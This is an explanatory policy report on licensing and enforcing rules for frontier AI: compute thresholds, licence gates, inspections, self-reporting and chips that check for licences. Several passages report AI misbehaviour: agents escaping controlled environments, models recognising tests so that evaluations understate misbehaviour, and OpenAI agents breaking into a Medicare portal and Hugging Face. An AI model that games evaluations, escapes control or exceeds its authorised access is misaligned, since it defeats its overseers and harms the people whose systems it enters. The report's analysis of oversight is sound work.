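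Models trained with more than 10^25 operations include GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and one built for the Saudi oil company Aramco. The pause in H.R. 10538 would therefore stop companies from training new models even if they were no larger than ones people have used for years without catastrophe. Its supporters can reply that developers get more capable models from the same compute every year, so a low threshold leaves a margin of safety.

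### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, a level of ability that takes C operations today will take C ÷ g^t operations in t years. The table applies this formula to a level that takes 10^25 operations now. The last column assumes 1,000 chips of the kind Meta used for Llama.

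| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 290 days |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 11 days |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | 32 hours |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 | 2 minutes |

The rates run from 3 to 60 times a year, which is the range of published estimates according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The estimates differ this much partly because researchers measure progress on different tests and treat better data differently. The top of the range is hard to believe as a lasting rate for general ability. At 60 times a year, someone could have matched GPT-4 by March 2026 with about three days of training on a single chip, and no developer has claimed anything close to that. But even at the lowest rate, a threshold of 10^25 meant to keep a particular ability out of reach would be nearly useless within a few years.

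DeepSeek-V3 shows that a model can fall below a compute threshold without being weak. In DeepSeek's own tests it beat Llama 3.1 405B on most measures, although Meta had released Llama only five months earlier and had used more than eleven times as much compute. The EU threshold covers Llama but not DeepSeek-V3. This one comparison doesn't establish how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling, and Llama may have been an inefficient model for its size.

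Barnett argues that governments must lower the compute threshold once smaller training runs can produce a catastrophically dangerous model. Belfield instead assumes the threshold will rise so that it catches only a small number of frontier systems.

Whether the compute threshold should rise over time depends on the danger. A rising threshold makes sense for cyberattacks, because a model that was alarmingly good at hacking two years ago is less of a threat once banks and hospitals use better models to find and fix their own weaknesses. But a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen stays dangerous however many better models exist, so a law meant to prevent irreversible harm needs a threshold that can fall.

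The FRONTIER Act fails this test. The bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website requires the under secretary to set thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk and account for gains in efficiency, but it allows the under secretary only to raise them. If better methods made a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the under secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

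S. 2938 allows its compute threshold to be raised or lowered, but only by a joint resolution, which must pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature. The bill's testing programme would last seven years. If training efficiency tripled every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations at the start would take about 4.6 × 10^22 by the end. The senators evidently saw the problem, because the bill requires the energy secretary to recommend ways of dealing with better algorithms. They may have kept the decision in Congress because they thought an agency should not extend its own reach.

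H.R. 10538, with its yearly adjustments, would adapt fastest. But a secretary who disliked the law could raise the threshold until the law covered almost nobody, unless Congress limited how far the threshold could move.

### What the count leaves out

Even an up-to-date threshold counts only training compute, so it leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the same model often does better if it runs for longer. For this reason, Epoch AI did not try to infer the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 from their test scores. Barnett notes that running a model enough to be dangerous may still require large clusters of chips, which a government could monitor, but such monitoring helps only while running the model remains expensive.

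Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to define. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose Larkfield uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act expressly adds the two stages together, so the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above its threshold. S. 2938 refers only to the computing power with which a system "was trained". Larkfield's lawyers could argue that producing the attempts is running the model, not training it, so those operations shouldn't count. The total is also harder to predict, because a developer may continue reinforcement learning for as long as the scores keep rising.

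Developers can get round a threshold more cheaply by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate answers written by a large one. Training a model of 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of such answers takes about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, a twelfth of the lower threshold, yet the small model may acquire much of the large one's ability. New York's legislature tried to address this in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

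Fine-tuning makes it unclear whose compute the law should count. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B and train it a little further. If the law counts only the new operations, it misses a person who uses a little compute to remove a frontier model's safeguards. Adding Meta's original run would turn a graduate student who adapts Llama to read medieval charters into a frontier developer. The pause in H.R. 10538 would forbid fine-tuning covered systems, according to The Standard, so the student might well be breaking the law. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Under that rule, neither the student nor the person removing the safeguards would usually count as the provider.

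### Tests, revenue or a combination

Governments could instead regulate models by what they can do. President Trump's voluntary framework does this with classified cyber tests. A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have the Commerce Department designate models by capability and require their developers to report dangerous activity within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

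A good test would catch a small, efficient model like DeepSeek's if it were dangerous and exclude a large but harmless one. But a test of hacking alone would miss a model that is poor at hacking and excellent at designing toxins, and it might catch a security company's defensive tool. The larger drawback is that a finished model can be tested only after the training that a licence is meant to control. A regulator could instead use the results of the developer's previous model, and require Larkfield to get approval for its next run if its last model had a dangerous score, but a new company would have no previous model to test.

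Company size is easier to establish, because auditors already check revenue. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from June, applied its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026). This protects start-ups and universities. But a laboratory can be dangerous without selling anything. When Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company following that plan could stay below any revenue threshold until it had built the kind of system the ban's supporters fear. A revenue threshold alone would also cover banks and retailers that train modest models for their own use.

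The definitions in the FRONTIER Act combine compute and money, although *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the bill's duties as depending on what a system can do. A "large frontier developer" must have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. Over the previous 36 months, it must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Outside verifiers would assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. The bill adds affiliated companies together, so Larkfield could not escape these requirements by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary.

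This would exempt the graduate student from the heavier duties, but it would also exempt a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing. The duties would apply only to developers that meet every condition, so each added condition would give developers another way to avoid the duties.

Under the EU's combined approach, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users. This makes the EU system better at catching small, powerful models, but developers can no longer tell from their own figures whether the law applies. That uncertainty is tolerable for a duty to assess risks and report accidents, but not for a criminal ban, because people should be able to know in advance what could send them to prison. If an American ban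 allowed officials to designate smaller models, it should punish only what a developer does after receiving notice.

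## How would a licence to develop advanced AI work?

A compute threshold determines only who has to apply for permission. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes what could happen next, in a scheme adapted from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. A developer would need approval from an imaginary regulator, the Federal AI Administration, to pass each of a series of gates. Larkfield, which plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, would reach the first gate long before it switched on its chips.

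### Permission to train

Larkfield would first talk informally with the regulator about the model's design and timetable, then report how much compute it planned to use. Any run above 10^26 operations would need approval, and the regulator could also require approval for a slightly smaller run or one with an unusual design. At this stage the regulator would decide only whether Larkfield had to apply, so a slow answer would do little harm as long as preparations could continue.

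A board of independent machine-learning experts and government officials then rules on every later step up to deployment. Larkfield must send the board full details of the model's architecture, training data, intended uses and training schedule. It must also name the data centres, which have to be secure enough for the model they will hold. A site that keeps out ordinary criminals might not be secure enough for a model that a foreign intelligence service would try to steal.

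The board looks most closely at Larkfield's forecast of how the model will score on tests during training. Developers save copies of a model at intervals, called checkpoints, and can test each one. Larkfield must predict the scores at each checkpoint, with a margin of error, and justify the predictions from its earlier models and the known relation between compute and performance. The forecast determines which safety and security measures must be in place when training starts. Larkfield has good reason to forecast honestly, because it pays for protection it doesn't need if the forecast is too high and risks a forced pause in the middle of the run if it is too low.

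Together these documents amount to a fairly modest safety case for training, since Larkfield only has to argue that it can make, store and test the model safely. Even that is more than a formality. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills because AI agents had escaped from controlled environments.

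If the board's deadline passes without a decision, the licence could be granted automatically or withheld until the board decides. American drug law has used both rules. Under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object to a new drug, after which the manufacturer could sell it. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60 days. Congress changed the rule in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, and silence from the FDA no longer counts as approval. But a company may still begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA stops it.

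The stricter rule suits frontier training better, because nobody can undo the theft of a model or be sure of regaining control of one that has escaped. But it lets a slow or hostile regulator block a run without giving reasons. If a chip costs $2 an hour, a developer waiting with 100,000 idle chips loses $4.8 million a day. A fair statute would probably set a deadline for a written decision and let Larkfield ask a court to enforce it, without treating a missed deadline as permission.

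### Tests during the run

The run would take nearly three months on 100,000 chips of the kind Meta used for Llama. Under *Certified Safe*, officials inspect the site during those months, confirm that the run matches the application, and compare the results at each checkpoint with the forecast. Larkfield might have predicted that its model would break into 10% to 20% of a set of practice networks a third of the way through the run. If the model breaks into 35%, Larkfield has to revise the rest of its forecast. The board can then demand tighter security, or stop the run if the new forecast describes a model it would not have authorised.

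Larkfield currently benefits from delay because it can keep training until the board objects. If the board spent three weeks on a checkpoint report, Larkfield would complete another quarter of the run before getting an answer. A licence could prevent this by requiring training to pause automatically whenever a score falls outside the forecast range.

While the model trains, the board and Larkfield also agree on requirements for release and plan an experiment to test each one. This is faster than drug approval, where each phase of trials depends on the results of the one before and the whole process takes years. But Larkfield will have spent about $400 million on chips before it knows exactly what it must prove, which will put the board under pressure to set requirements that the model can meet. Publishing the main requirements before training would reduce that pressure.

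### Permission to deploy

Once training ends, Larkfield carries out the agreed experiments and the board checks the results against the list. Larkfield might claim in its safety case that the public version will not give a novice serious help in making a pathogen. It could support this with biologists' tests of a version without safeguards, figures on how many harmful requests its filters catch, and evidence that thieves could not take the weights and remove the filters. If the biologists get dangerous help from the version they test, the claim depends entirely on the filters and the security around the weights.

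An approval under *Certified Safe* states how Larkfield may deploy the model and what safety measures it must maintain. Larkfield can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, but it cannot recall published weights even if ordered to, so a board that permits publication gives up most of its power to reverse its decision.

A missed deadline should not count as approval at this stage either. But the model now exists, so Larkfield could use it internally while it waits. *Certified Safe* lists covert internal deployment as one way a firm might evade the system. The training licence should therefore specify what Larkfield may do with the model before the board decides on release.

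### Monitoring, renewal and withdrawal

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor for up to 40 years and can renew it for 20 years at a time. If the operator applies for renewal at least five years before the licence expires, it may keep running the reactor until the commission decides. This default is reasonable for a reactor, which does the same thing for decades and supplies a city with power.

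Developers replace their leading models every year or two, so a licence for a single model would rarely last long enough to need renewal. Changes in what a model can do matter more than its age. *Certified Safe* mentions chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to work through a problem in steps. Its discovery immediately made every sufficiently capable model better at hard problems, without any change to the weights. A useful licence would require new tests after a discovery like that, and whenever Larkfield trained the model further or connected it to powerful new tools. Renewal at fixed intervals makes more sense for a company's general permission to develop AI.

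A regulator has to be able to withdraw approval faster than it grants it. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX in 2024 until airlines had inspected the planes, and *Certified Safe* would give the AI regulator a similar power to recall models. Larkfield could dispute a recall order, but only after taking the model offline.

### How the existing proposals differ

Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 lets developers train a model without permission. Under the text published by the US Congress, a developer may deploy a covered model only if it takes part in a Department of Energy testing programme and gives the department whatever it requests, which may include code, training data and weights. The department would try to defeat the model's safeguards with attacks at least as good as those it expects from real attackers. It would also estimate how likely the model is to deceive its operators or escape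 their control, and give the developer a report. The bill sets no pass mark, so Larkfield could apparently release its model immediately, even if the report were very bad.

The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not define "participate". If Larkfield only has to hand over its model, a slow test would not delay its release, but if it has to wait for the report, the department could hold up the release indefinitely. The ban on deployment has no starting date of its own, and the department has 90 days to create the programme, so developers might briefly be required to participate before the programme exists. Developers could still legally use their models internally throughout, because the bill counts a model as deployed only when the developer gives outsiders access.

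S. 2938 makes more sense as a way to gather evidence for a later licensing law. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary must recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have at most 270 days of testing to draw on. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly become active regulation. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 as the latest action, so it has made no progress so far. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put a testing programme of the same name into a wider package that also covers children's use of chatbots, according to a summary from her Senate office.

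The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require two kinds of permission once its pause ended. A company would need a charter to develop or sell advanced models, and each model would need federal approval before deployment, the Los Angeles Times reported. The new department could inspect models before release, and a company that broke the law could lose its authorisation, according to Tom's Guide. The FAA similarly certifies both airlines and types of aircraft. Sanders and Casar promise "model review processes" in their summary but leave the department to decide what evidence a developer must submit. A statute that makes unlicensed work a crime should be more specific and at least set deadlines.

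*A Narrow Path* (ControlAI, 2024) divides the licences differently. A developer would need a licence before a large training run, the operator of a large data centre would need one for its computing power, and anyone who planned to extend an approved model's abilities significantly would have to apply again. The data-centre licence would give the regulator a second source of information, because the operator would also be accountable for how its chips are used.

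### China's checks before release

China already checks generative AI before release. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, not a licence, but the company cannot lawfully release the service to the public until the regulator accepts the filing.

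The company tests the model itself or hires someone to do it. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company must ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The standard covers 31 kinds of risk, including subversion of state power, discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets. A provincial office reviews the results and passes the application to the national regulator.

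China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. A government can evidently check a few hundred AI services a year without halting its industry. But the Chinese tests mostly concern what a model says, and marking answers to a fixed list of questions is much easier than finding out whether a model could escape its developer's control. The rules also don't apply to a company that trains a model but doesn't release it to the public, so they would not stop a dangerous training run.

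| Design | Before training | Before release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Approval of each large run | Approval after agreed experiments | A board of experts and officials |
| S. 2938 | Nothing | Participation in federal tests, with no pass mark | Nobody has to approve the model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A charter for the company | Approval of each model | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
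| ControlAI's plan | A training licence | A new application for major extensions | A national AI regulator |
| China's rules | Nothing | Security assessment and registration | Provincial and national internet regulators |

### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

A licence to develop advanced AI would borrow two ideas from drug approval. The first is that the seller must produce the evidence. In 1937 an American company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law then required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The second idea is to expose a few people first, and more people later if the early results are good.

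The comparison with drug trials fails because a pill has the same chemical composition in the trial and in the pharmacy, but an AI model that answers questions safely in a chat window may behave quite differently when a customer gives it a web browser, a set of passwords and an instruction to work all night. Testers cannot try every combination of tools and prompts. An AI system can also harm people who have never used it, whereas drugs mainly harm the people who take them.

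Reactor licensing shows how to separate permission to build from permission to operate, and how to make security part of the licence. But engineers understand reactor physics well enough to calculate what will happen if a pump fails. Nobody can read a large model's weights and calculate how it will behave. A model is also easier to move than a reactor, because a thief can copy it and run it in another country.

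Aircraft certification is the most useful model for procedure, including the negotiated list of requirements. *Certified Safe* supports this choice by citing only two fatalities in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure is out of date, because a collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people. It also left out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in an aircraft that the FAA had certified. Flying is still very safe, but much of that safety comes from decades of crash investigations, and frontier AI has no comparable record of past failures.

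The deeper difference is in how engineers prove that a disaster is unlikely. The FAA expects an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of separate systems. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft is in danger only when all three fail in the same hour, the risk is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. This works only if the failures are independent. Larkfield could use a second copy of its model to check the first, but a prompt that makes one copy fail will probably make the other fail too.

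### Can tests support an approval?

Because Larkfield has no reliable parts to combine, it has to rely heavily on testing the whole model. Suppose it tries 10,000 harmful requests and the safeguards hold every time. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, so Larkfield can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. A service that receives 100 million such requests a day could still have up to 30,000 failures daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, Larkfield would need about three billion trials without a failure.

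This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, and that assumption is becoming harder to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, found that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic gave a specific example in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so many signs that the model recognised its tests that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. (Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.)

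Researchers can partly address this by building tests from records of real use, and they can sometimes suppress the internal patterns that appear when a model recognises a test. When Anthropic suppressed such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour became somewhat more common, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look better than it was.

Tests of ability are also becoming too easy to measure the most capable models precisely. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the set. If a licence had set a limit of 40 hours, that result would not have justified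 either refusing or approving the model. Newer models are more capable, so measuring them requires longer tasks, which are slow and expensive to write.

Tests are much better at supporting a refusal than an approval. If a model breaks into a well-defended network without help, the board knows it has that ability, but a model that fails may have it too. A developer can still contest a refusal by arguing that success on practice networks does not prove a danger to real ones.

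Supporters of licensing reply that the developer should bear the burden of proof, as drug companies and aircraft manufacturers do. If Larkfield cannot show that its model is safe, the board refuses the licence, so poor tests are a reason to withhold licences rather than to abandon licensing. This is a good answer to the view that a regulator must prove danger before it acts. It also gives developers a strong incentive to pay for better tests, since they cannot sell anything without them.

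But a burden of proof only determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. If no existing test could satisfy the board, licensing would become a ban that the legislature never voted for. If the board lowered its standard to avoid that, the public might trust a certificate that proved very little. The board should probably grant no more freedom than the evidence supports. Larkfield might get permission to run its model on its own servers for 500 vetted customers, without access to the open internet, and later apply for a wider release. To approve this, the board would mainly need evidence that the restrictions work. Testers can check by trying to get round them, although a sufficiently capable model might find a way that the testers missed.

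### Who would examine the applications?

*Certified Safe* argues that a high threshold keeps the workload manageable, but Epoch AI's projections for 2026 and 2030 imply about 48 new models above it each year. If each application occupied ten specialists for six months, the regulator would need about 240 specialists, plus inspectors and lawyers. The lower threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bring in more applications, and *Certified Safe* also warns that better algorithms could make the number unmanageable.

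Hiring even 240 people would be difficult. Most US federal salaries stop at around $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Britain's AI Security Institute has still recruited more than 100 technical staff, so governments can attract some capable people with interesting work and early access to models. S. 2938 provides no new money for its testing programme. Congress could fund it by charging applicants, as the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do, with lower fees for small firms.

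A regulator that is short of experts may let companies do part of its work. The FAA relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and a House committee concluded in 2020 that some of them failed to pass on important safety information. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, because the people who know most about Larkfield's model work for Larkfield. The regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing outside testers itself, paying them from the application fees and giving them the same access to the model as Larkfield's staff.

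## How would a government find out about violations?

A licensing board examines only the developers that apply to it. To enforce a licence or a ban, a government must also find developers that never apply and notice when a licensed company breaks its conditions. The difficulty depends mostly on the size of the operation.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Larkfield's training run would use 100,000 chips for nearly three months. With servers and cooling, each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the site uses about 140 megawatts, as much as about 115,000 American homes. That would be hard to hide, because a utility has to build the connection, local officials see the building plans, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. Larkfield must also sign a contract to buy the chips from one of a few suppliers or rent them from a cloud company.

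A run of 10^25 operations, where the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill starts, is much harder to spot. 1,000 chips could finish it in 290 days while drawing about 1.4 megawatts, less than many hospitals use. The pause would therefore be harder to police from outside than a licence that starts at 10^26 operations. Power use also shows only that the chips are busy, not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

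Sales records identify a chip's first buyer, but that buyer may pass it on or rent it out. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia and faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. American officials investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and the Commerce Department added it to an export blacklist only on 23 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he hadn't known of any diversion. Chinese developers had also found a legal way to use restricted chips, by renting them in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November.

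Other important activities leave almost no trace outside the company. A researcher can explain a new training algorithm on a whiteboard, and an experiment on fifty chips looks like ordinary business computing. If Larkfield's finished model has 400 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, it takes up 800 gigabytes, and a thief could carry it away on a pocket-sized drive. Someone could commit the British bill's offence of automated AI research entirely through small experiments, so evidence of it would have to come from inside the company.

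### Registers and inspections in the British bill

The monitoring powers in ControlAI's May draft begin with the suppliers of computing power. The home secretary may designate suppliers for regulation, giving priority to those with a significant share of the national supply. Each designated supplier must keep a register of who its customers are, how much computing power they receive and, as far as it knows, what they want it for. It must also regularly report its total capacity and the share that goes to each large customer.

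The words "as far as the supplier knows" are a weakness, because the draft doesn't oblige the supplier to ask. The definition of a large customer is also weak, because it depends on the customer's share of one supplier's capacity. If the home secretary set the cut-off at 5%, Larkfield could rent 4,000 chips from each of five suppliers that own 100,000 apiece, and no supplier would have to list it in its return. Those 20,000 chips could reach 10^25 operations in about two weeks if Larkfield can make the five sites work together. Officials could still find it by asking for all five registers and adding up the entries, but a cut-off based on the number of chips would work better. A company that owns its chips has no supplier to report on it, so the government would depend largely on the company's own reports.

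Any supplier, designated or not, must tell the home secretary if it knows or suspects that someone is using its chips in connection with an offence. British banks have a similar duty for money laundering, and they and other firms file more than 800,000 reports a year, many of them out of caution. A bank can see where money goes, but a cloud company usually can't see what a model is learning, only how many chips a customer uses and how much data moves between them. Money-laundering law also makes it a crime to tip off the customer. The draft has no such rule, so a supplier could lawfully tell Larkfield about the report.

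The home secretary could then send inspectors to carry out a "challenge inspection", as the draft calls it. They could visit any company that has monitoring duties or that the home secretary reasonably suspects of developing superintelligence or automating AI research. They could enter business premises at a reasonable time, copy records, demand explanations and run their own tests on the company's AI systems. They could not use this power to enter a private home, so police would need an ordinary search warrant to look for stolen weights on someone's home computer.

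Inspectors may order Larkfield not to watch or record their tests, because the company could otherwise train its next model to do well on the same questions. The order would be hard to enforce while the model runs on Larkfield's machines, which normally log every request, and while Larkfield's engineers are in the room to help. Inspectors could copy the model to a government computer, but that would give thieves a second place to steal it from.

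### Three kinds of order

Suppose inspectors find that Larkfield's unfinished model can break into far more practice networks than its last one. The home secretary could first issue a preservation notice, which forbids Larkfield to delete or alter specified data and systems. The notice is needed because developers routinely delete old logs and checkpoints. The notice could also force Larkfield to keep a dangerous model it would rather destroy.

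A suspension notice would make Larkfield stop a specified activity or switch off specified equipment. To issue one, the home secretary must reasonably believe that Larkfield has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence.

The home secretary may issue an emergency direction even if there has been no breach, provided that a precursor skill in Larkfield's model has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. The direction must set out the evidence, and the home secretary must consider whether something less restrictive would do. The direction lasts for up to six months, and the home secretary can renew it for up to six months at a time after reviewing it and giving Parliament a statement of reasons.

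The draft sets no maximum length for a suspension notice. If there was some evidence of a likely breach, a minister could therefore use one to stop Larkfield for two years without explaining this to Parliament. The drafters could fix this by applying the six-month limit to suspension notices too.

The House of Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government has rejected the related idea of an AI "kill switch". Sobel had proposed one in an amendment to a separate cyber security bill, to let ministers shut down data centres as a last resort in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

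### Evaluators inside the company

In the United States, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators in AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the serious bills now in Congress, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations instead. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

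An evaluator working inside Larkfield could learn about algorithms and small experiments that satellite images and electricity bills would not reveal. But on-site evaluators can still miss serious problems. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives in 2012, although dozens of federal examiners worked in the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warning signs. Larkfield could likewise withhold information from an evaluator if it chose which experiments to show.

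### Why harsh penalties require a way to confess

Much of the evidence would have to come from people who might be guilty themselves. Under the British draft, an individual who develops superintelligence could go to prison for life. Suppose a Larkfield engineer finds that a training run has accidentally produced a model that is very good at hacking. Reporting it would give prosecutors evidence of a substantial risk, which is one of the things they must prove to get a conviction.

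A company in this position might compare the expected penalties for staying silent and for reporting. If it stays silent, it faces a penalty F with probability q, so its expected penalty is q × F. If it reports, it faces a reduced penalty R. It has a financial reason to report only if R is less than q × F. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the discount for reporting has to be more than 90%. Doubling every penalty doesn't help, because it doubles both R and q × F. To strengthen the incentive to report, the government has to catch more of the companies that stay silent or give a larger discount to those that report.

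The draft requires the home secretary to create a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from reporting accidents. A company would have to show that it had taken prescribed precautions. The scheme could also reduce the liability of people who inform on someone else's offence before they come under investigation. Competition authorities use roughly the same method to break up cartels.

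The condition about precautions limits protection to careful companies. Careless ones probably have more accidents and would still have good reason to hide them, but dropping the condition would weaken the penalty for carelessness. American aviation has used a similar compromise since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional rule violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. NASA runs the system and removes the names, so pilots do not have to trust the agency that can take away their licences.

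Employees need separate protection, because the draft can make them liable for taking part in their employer's offence. It would give them secure, anonymised channels to law enforcement, make retaliation a crime, and grant immunity to those who reported in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The last condition could deny immunity to a junior engineer who kept quiet for months before reporting. The act would take effect three months after royal assent, but the home secretary would have six months to set up both schemes, so employees could go without these protections for the first three months that the offences were in force.

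Congress has a bill on the same subject, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that the bill already meets most of the requirements for a strong law, but could leave contracted evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI laws unprotected. The gap for evaluators becomes more serious as companies hire outside auditors, whose staff may be the first people without shares in Larkfield to see a problem. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting have enough support in Congress to override a presidential veto.

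### Chips that check for a licence

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building part of the enforcement into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the chip.

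Such a device could block large computations unless the owner had a current licence. The check could use digital signatures, which web browsers already use to confirm that a bank's website is genuine. The regulator would use a secret key to sign a short message permitting, for example, 100,000 listed chips to train one model with up to 3 × 10^26 operations until 31 March. The processor beside each chip would store a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but not create them. Before passing work to the chip, the processor would check the signature, the chip's identity, the date and the number of operations used so far.

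The last check is the hardest because a single chip cannot detect that it is part of a large training run. Each chip in Larkfield's run performs about 3 × 10^21 operations, no more than a chip that spends the same three months answering customers' questions. To detect the run, the chips would have to exchange authenticated messages and add up the work done on the same model.

Some of the technology exists. Confidential computing encrypts data while a chip processes it and can prove to a distant user that the machine is set up as promised. Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 that it did not yet work for jobs spread over several AI chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. An enclosure that could withstand a foreign intelligence service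 is much harder to build, and early versions might have to be less secure. Chips already in data centres would not have the device, so developers could avoid the licence for some years by using old hardware.

Whoever holds the signing keys could stop a large part of a country's AI computing. The proposal leaves open who should hold them, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states acting together. If the owner holds the keys, the device can help an honest company prove what it did but cannot stop a dishonest one. If a regulator holds them, a thief could steal them and issue licences, and a vindictive government could let its critics' licences lapse. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips should stop working unless they are updated regularly, perhaps every three months. A long government shutdown might then switch off a hospital's systems as well as Larkfield's.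 Splitting the key so that a regulator and an independent body must both sign would reduce the risk of abuse but make delays more likely. A safer design would also permanently exempt small workloads, and the proposal includes "irrevocably allowed workloads" among its possible rules.

### How quickly governments learned of the 2026 incidents

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. The harm was minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had seen patient records.

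OpenAI found out about the Medicare breach because of a different attack. Between 11 and 13 July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, it established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It told the public on 21 July. It then searched billions of earlier agent runs and had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August.

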